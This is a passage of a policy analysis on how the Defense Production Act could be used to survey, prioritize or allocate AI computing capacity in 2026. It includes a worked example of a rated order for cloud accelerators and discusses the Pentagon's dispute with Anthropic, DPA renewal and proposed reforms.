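The department took 88 days to issue its single survey but 317 days just to propose the permanent rule. The survey was faster, but by late 2026 its answers were almost three years old and could not have shown where companies had since built new clusters.

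### Compulsory surveys in late 2026

The bureau still runs surveys under section 705. On November 16, 2026, it began notifying about 500 manufacturers, material producers and service providers of a survey on additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. It is conducting the survey with the Defense Department. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) reproduces much of the government's announcement, which does not call the survey mandatory, though the bureau's section 705 surveys normally are.

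The questions cover capital spending, how heavily firms use their machines, supplies of metal powder and other materials, and software. Individual answers are exempt from freedom of information requests. The two departments plan to use the combined results to set common standards for approving parts and to decide where to invest.

This survey is a useful model for compute because it covers how machines are used as well as how many there are. In a similar survey, the bureau could ask data centers what share of their AI chips is in use and how long current customers have reserved them. The bureau can survey 500 firms in an industry with many small suppliers, so the number of large AI data center operators should not be an obstacle. The bigger risk is that Congress will let the survey power lapse on December 11.

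### Whether anyone must report AI computing capacity now

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no general federal duty to report AI computing capacity. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers to let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service notes that the process is voluntary and could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. The process also concerns models' cyber capabilities, so even if every developer took part, the government would not learn from it who owned which clusters.

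Export controls require some reporting. A Commerce rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule exempts shipments to qualifying companies with US headquarters, but the exporter must report them. These reports can help officials find some American-owned compute abroad, but they do not cover chips that stay in the United States.

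The same rule requires a license for chips going to a data center that supplies large amounts of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For 16-bit numbers, the limit equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, less than 1 percent of the cluster threshold in the 2023 order.

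Energy agencies may soon know more about domestic data centers. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey, starting in 2027, of every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 respondents to spend an average of 8.7 hours each. The EIA did not say in its notice whether responses would be mandatory.

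The threshold covers far smaller sites than the 2023 order did. The 100,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would need about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. But electricity use is only a rough guide to AI capacity, because ordinary servers use power too and newer chips do more work with the same power. The EIA would also publish only combined figures, and a law generally restricts the underlying data to statistical uses, so emergency officials might have to ask the same companies for the data again.

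Other measures use higher power thresholds. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a federal decision requiring utilities to list in a large-load registry any customers that use 50 megawatts or more. It also reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring the EIA to add computing sites to an existing form. In November, Representatives Barragán and Beyer proposed annual environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

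These measures could help officials locate large sites and identify whom to question. They would help less in identifying who controls the chips, because the company that pays for the electricity may rent its building to a cloud provider, which rents the computing power to an AI developer.

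## What a priority order for computing capacity would involve

A complete list of clusters would show officials where the country's computing capacity was, but they would still need an ordinary contract, a priority-rated order or an allocation order to use any of it.

### How the act's words fit compute

Title I lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Congress wrote those words in 1950 for heavy industry, but they fit computing well enough. A chip is a material, an hour of cloud time is a service, and a data center is a facility.

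Legal scholars have mostly accepted that the act covers AI. Baker (2021), a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, suggested in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that the government could give itself priority for cloud computing in a crisis. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that agencies could use both Title I and Title III to obtain graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, for a public cloud. Bullock (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, listed the act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing advanced AI.

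The government could issue three different orders, which would affect different people and raise different legal questions.

| Order | Who receives it | Whose work it delays | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for new chips | Companies that sell chips or servers | Other chip buyers | Whether foreign factories must honor the rating |
| Priority for time on running machines | Companies that rent out compute | Customers with reservations | Whether a company that uses its machines only for its own work must accept |
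| Allocation of compute | Any holder of compute that the order names | Anyone whose use the order limits | How far the president's power to set conditions extends |

It is unclear whether any agency has placed a rated order for compute. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that defense agencies regularly put priority ratings on their purchases, including software and IT services, so some chips or cloud time have probably already reached the military under a rating. Baker and Rozenshtein discuss larger interventions, such as pushing commercial customers off a cluster, only as possibilities.

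### Chips ahead of other buyers

A rated order for new accelerators, the specialized chips used for most AI work, would go to a company that sells them, such as Nvidia, or to a maker of complete servers. If the company could not meet every delivery date, cloud providers and AI developers with unrated orders would have to wait longer.

This is the most conventional of the three orders, because the government would be buying an existing product on ordinary terms. It could even buy for an ally. Baker points out that in 2003 the United States gave its highest rating, DX, to an order of GPS receivers for British forces in Iraq.

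A priority order for Nvidia's chips would be difficult to fill because Nvidia designs them but relies on other companies to make them, above all TSMC in Taiwan. Accelerators also need memory chips, which were scarce in 2026 and come largely from South Korean companies. Nvidia would have to pass the priority rating on to these foreign suppliers, but it may not bind them, as in the 2021 chip shortage.

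Even a cooperative manufacturer would need months to make new wafers, so a priority order would work best on chips that were finished or nearly finished. It could change who received the next shipment, with little effect on its size.

Some companies design accelerators for their own data centers. A company that had never sold these chips could refuse a rated order for them, because the rules let a firm refuse orders for goods it makes only for its own use. But if the company rented out time on the chips, the government could order that time instead.

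Production funding could add capacity, but only over years. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Baker suggests that the government could use Title III to fund an American manufacturer and guarantee to buy its machines. That might help in a later emergency, but not in one that had already begun.

### Time on machines that are already running

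A rated order for computing time would go to a cloud provider or another company that rents out its machines. The provider would have to move other customers' reservations if it could not otherwise start the government's work by the required date. Section 707 would protect it from those customers' claims in American courts.

The government could also order access to a finished AI model instead of the computers that run it. Rozenshtein describes this as moving to the front of the queue for the same product everyone else gets, and considers the government's power to do this well established.

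The law is less clear for a developer that trains models on its own cluster and has never rented it out. Commerce's rules let a firm reject an order for "a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seem to think they can make companies accept orders for things the companies do not normally supply. He doubts that the act clearly supports this, and says Congress should say so openly if it wants agencies to have this power.

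Many developers rent their machines from cloud providers, so an agency could often avoid the question by sending its order to the provider instead. The provider could not say that renting out compute was outside its business, and the developer would be one more customer who had to give up computing time.

A smaller problem is whether the act covers university supercomputers. Baker found that the Commerce Department's regulations mention academic institutions in one definition of a "person" but leave them out of another. He thinks the act's own definition, which is broad enough to include universities, should prevail, but he expects the difference could lead to a lawsuit.

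A cloud provider with a rated order might also want to use the rating to buy more accelerators to keep its other customers. Ratings do not normally cover production equipment or plant expansion, and it is unclear whether extra accelerators count as either. If they do, the provider would have to fill the order mainly from machines it already had.

### An invented order for 20,000 accelerators

Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators and customers have reserved 95 percent of them. The operator receives a rated order for 20,000 accelerators for 60 days, starting immediately. This hypothetical example assumes that all the accelerators are interchangeable and run day and night.

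The government is asking for 20,000 × 24 × 60 = 28.8 million accelerator-hours. The operator can supply a quarter of that from unreserved machines and must take the rest from existing customers.

| | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours over 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | 20,000 | 28.8 million |
| Supplied from unreserved machines | 5,000 | 7.2 million |
| Taken from existing customers | 15,000 | 21.6 million |
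| Left for existing customers | 80,000 | 115.2 million |

Existing customers lose about 16 percent of their reserved time. The operator could spread the loss evenly or remove a few customers completely. An even cut could disrupt every large training run on the site, though it sounds fairer, because a run set up for a fixed number of linked machines may not work well on fewer.

Without the rating, the government could use only the 5,000 free machines and would need 240 days to get the same amount of computing, 180 days longer than with it. When the order ends, the displaced customers can use the 5,000 spare machines to catch up, but they also need 180 days to recover their 21.6 million accelerator-hours. Operators cannot store unused computing time, so one that is nearly full recovers slowly.

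The operator may lose very little. It can charge the government about what it charges others, and it now sells all its capacity instead of 95 percent. Its customers have much more reason to object, although the operator may worry that they will move to a competitor.

The start date could matter as much as the rating. If reservations for 15,000 accelerators were due to end within 45 days, an agency that could wait that long would not have to interrupt any current reservation, though some customers would be unable to renew.

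The agency would also need people, software and data ready when the machines became available. If it took two weeks to prepare, 20,000 reserved accelerators would sit idle, wasting 6.7 million accelerator-hours, almost a third of the computing time the other customers had given up.

### Reserving compute or limiting its use

A rated order speeds up work that the government wants done, but it is a poor way to slow or stop other work. In the example, customers still have 80,000 accelerators, and one customer could use most of them for a very large training run. An agency could try to buy the remaining time and leave the machines idle, but the rules do not let buyers use ratings to get goods or services before they need them.

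The government would need an allocation order to limit others' use of computing capacity. Such an order could require every large operator to set aside a fifth of its capacity for hospitals or defense against cyberattacks. It could also cap the number of accelerators any customer may use for one job. The set-aside would resemble wartime rationing, in which officials move a scarce resource to more urgent uses. Rozenshtein notes that the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian production during the Korean War.

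A cap on training runs would be harder to defend if its purpose was to stop the work rather than to free machines for other uses. The government could cite the act's wording, which allows allocation "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Opponents could answer that the cap was disguised AI regulation. Rozenshtein expects courts to be skeptical of such broad readings of the act under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

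Section 101(b) requires findings before the government controls the civilian market for "any material", but it does not mention services or facilities. Officials might therefore argue that they could ration cloud time without making the findings. A customer could reply that chips are a material and that renting them out is a way of distributing them. A president could avoid this argument by making the findings anyway.

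There are few precedents for using the allocation power. Baker wrote in 2021 that the executive branch appeared not to have used it since the Korean War, apart from arrangements for civilian aircraft. This account overlooks FEMA's 2020 limits on mask exports, but those applied to goods at the border and offer little guidance on allocating the capacity of a working data center.

A closer parallel is the Department of Energy's March 13, 2026 order requiring Sable Offshore, an oil company, to "immediately prioritize and allocate" transport through its pipeline system in California. The pipeline had been shut since a spill in 2015, and a court-approved settlement required state fire officials to agree before it could reopen. According to the Roosevelt Institute (2026), oil was flowing again within days of the order.

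The Justice Department's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) had concluded ten days earlier that an order under the act could override state law. California sued Sable, and the company asked a federal court to confirm that it did not have to follow state law. A federal judge rejected an argument from California, but Law360's *Feds gain ground in energy permit turf war with states* reported that experts could not recall an appeals court ruling on the issue, and that one called it unsettled.

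If its view prevails, the government might be able to override state limits on a data center's generators or water use. But Sable wanted to pump oil, and the order helped it against the state, so the case is weak evidence about an operator that did not want to comply. An owner who had to leave machines idle would also have a stronger grievance than a supplier whom the government was paying. Baker expects lawsuits over AI to include claims under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments.

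### How far the medical comparison holds

Redirecting computing capacity that is already running is easier than making ventilators was, in that it requires no new factory. General Motors needed almost five months to fill its contract, even with an idle plant and a willing partner. A cloud operator could probably reassign accelerators in days, once it had a contract and the agency had work to run.

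Compute is also easier to give back than masks, which are used up. In the example, the customers get their 15,000 accelerators back after 60 days.

The drawback is that an order for existing compute adds almost no new capacity, whereas federal mask orders gave manufacturers a reason to expand. In the computing example, three-quarters of the capacity the government gains is taken from other customers, much as priority ratings for vaccines displaced other medicines. The displaced customers could include hospitals or companies defending themselves against the same emergency, and the operator may not know what each customer uses its computing power for.

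An order for new chips would face limits similar to those in 2021, when full factories in other countries restricted what an American order could achieve. A government that needed more compute within weeks would have to take it from current users.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over the terms of use for its Claude models. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Hegseth had given the department 180 days to make its AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

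Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until that Friday to agree. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, described three possible penalties. Anthropic could lose its contract, the Pentagon could label it a supply chain risk, or the government could invoke the act to use its products without its approval.

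Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands that the government might have made. One was for the same model without the contractual limits. The government would have argued that it was buying an existing product on different terms, while Anthropic would have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a product it didn't offer to anyone. The priority rules give Anthropic some support, because a firm may normally refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. But the allocation power's language about conditions favors the government. Bullock, whom Rozenshtein cites, thought neither side was certain to win.

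The government could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety limits. That would look much more like an order for a new product, although the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such a demand with the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act than it had against Apple, because the older law it used then did not expressly grant power to compel production. But forced retraining could also raise the question of whether a company's training choices are protected speech.

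On February 27, the day of the deadline, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) still described use of the act as a threat. The Pentagon appears not to have issued a formal order afterward. The law firm Jones Walker says the government turned to a procurement blacklist instead. The blacklist undercut the case for compulsion, because a rated order is supposed to secure something the government needs, and a blacklist stops agencies from buying it. Rozenshtein had already pointed out the tension between calling Anthropic a security risk and calling its technology essential.

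An order for raw computing time would avoid some of these problems, since the buyer supplies its own software. But cloud providers also restrict what customers may do with the machines. A provider that objected to the government's planned use could argue, as Anthropic might have, that these restrictions were part of its regular terms.

### The reported discussion about Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, and the company reinstated him 11 days later. The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed using the act to pressure Nvidia's board into bringing Huang back.

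The Pentagon denied the Post's report. A defense official told Newsweek that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his senior officials had made such a proposal (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Post's sources and the defense official were all unnamed, so outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right.

The act gives the president no power over a company's choice of executives. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* reports that, according to an administration official, the government could instead make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military work. The usual limits on rated orders would have made this hard to do lawfully, since Nvidia could have refused to make products it did not already supply. The government would also have had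 to pay roughly the normal price, so any loss to Nvidia would have come from neglecting better customers or more profitable products.

Even if the Post's account is accurate, it does not show that the act influenced the board. President Trump said he had "convinced" the directors himself, and he and Vice President Vance were involved in the talks.

### Money for the electric grid

Accelerators need electricity, and the government has used the act more openly to expand the power supply. On April 20, 2026, President Trump signed *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), which found that transformers, transmission lines, substations and other grid equipment were essential to national defense. It cited long production times and dependence on imports. A companion document, *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), covered large energy projects, including the cost of preparing sites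 and getting permits.

Both determinations rely on Title III, so they let the Energy Department pay for new capacity but do not give anyone's orders priority. Neither mentions data centers or chips. Data centers, like every other user of the grid, could benefit if the money relieved a shortage of transformers.

The money comes from $1 billion that Congress provided in July 2025 for use under the act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists what the department had announced by late October:

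- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California
- up to $50 million for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia
- $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York

Only the transmission project directly concerned the grid, and it accounted for about 8 percent of the $592 million on this list. It should add some 290 megawatts of capacity over two years. That is enough to power roughly 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips, not counting cooling and other equipment, but the lines will serve the region's customers in general.

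A separate authority in the act, section 101(c), could get electricity to data centers sooner. It allows the government to set priorities and allocations to maximize domestic energy supplies, after the president makes three findings. The government used it during the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Baker suggests that officials might use it in an emergency to keep data centers running, though other users might then have to go without electricity.

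### Whether the power will be available

All of this depends on the Defense Production Act, which Congress has lately renewed for only months at a time. The 2014 renewal lasted five years. The 2019 renewal lasted six, expiring on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not revive the act until November.

| Renewal | When it became law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap law | November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
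| Annual defense law | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap budget law | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The latest renewal extended the act by only 72 days. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of that law, changed the expiration date in a single sentence. The Senate passed the whole package 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. These votes suggest little opposition to another short extension, although members were voting mainly on the budget.

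In early December 2026 the act was still in force but close to expiring. Federal funding runs out the day the act expires, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported on November 25 that Congress still had to pass full-year budgets or another stopgap. Lawmakers could attach a further extension to either, but they have let the act lapse before. The Congressional Research Service also lists a lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War.

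If the act lapsed on December 11, an operator would still have to honor the rating into February if the agency had signed the 60-day order from the example on December 10. An agency that waited until December 12 could offer only an ordinary contract. An allocation order might not survive a lapse. Haynes Boone quotes the clause that preserves contracts and other obligations "entered into" before the act expires, and a company may not be entering into an obligation when the government imposes one.

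### What the reform bill would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would temporarily end this uncertainty by renewing the DPA until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. In June, Representative Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the bill's text to the annual defense bill. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

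The bill would add a condition to Title I requiring a national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a limit on the priority power in general. In Davidson's text, however, the condition appears in section 101(b), which covers only control of the general civilian market. On that reading, an agency could still place the order for 20,000 accelerators without an emergency, but could ration compute across the country only during one.

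The condition might not restrain a president much in either case, because a president could cite an old emergency or declare a new one. The grid determinations of April 2026 relied on an energy emergency that Trump had declared 15 months earlier.

A time limit in the same text would probably matter more. The government could control the general distribution of a material for at most a year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that the extension was essential. That would allow the government to ration chips during a short emergency but not permanently. Like the present law, the limit refers only to materials, so it might not cover cloud time.

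The bill would also raise the maximum fine for breaking the priority rules from $10,000 to $100,000, still a trivial sum for a large cloud company. It would let officials waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies. Its changes to Title I would not settle whether a company must accept an order for something it does not normally supply, which is one of the main doubts about private clusters.

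### Arguments over wide use

Supporters of using the act widely argue that an emergency is a bad time to write a new law. The act already exists, agencies have rules for it, and its definition of national defense is broad enough to cover a cyberattack or a pandemic. Baker, who makes a more careful version of this case, would keep the allocation power for extreme situations, such as a war or a rival's sudden breakthrough in AI, but wants Congress and industry to agree on its limits beforehand. Otherwise, he warns, the government could lose time in court when it most needs to act.

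Critics say the act has drifted far from its purpose. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have used an expanding idea of national defense to subsidize favored industries. Roll Call reported that officials announced several energy projects alongside Republicans in contested races shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, which gives this argument some support. The National Taxpayers Union warns that overusing the act could jeopardize its use in real crises. It quotes Phil Gramm, a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who called the act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" after its use in the California energy crisis.

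Schadlow, in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, takes a position between the two. She supports using the act for a clear strategic purpose, but fears that without a plan it will become another program that benefits particular companies. She quotes a retired congressman with long defense experience who thought that almost nobody, himself included, really understood the law.

The complaint about subsidies is strong, but it applies mainly to Title III and is weaker against a short, paid order for computing time during an attack on hospitals or power stations. The Anthropic dispute is more relevant to such an order. Hegseth threatened to use the act to win an argument over contract terms when there was no shortage, and companies that expect more such threats have a reason to prepare their legal defenses now. They could use the same defenses against an order in a real emergency.
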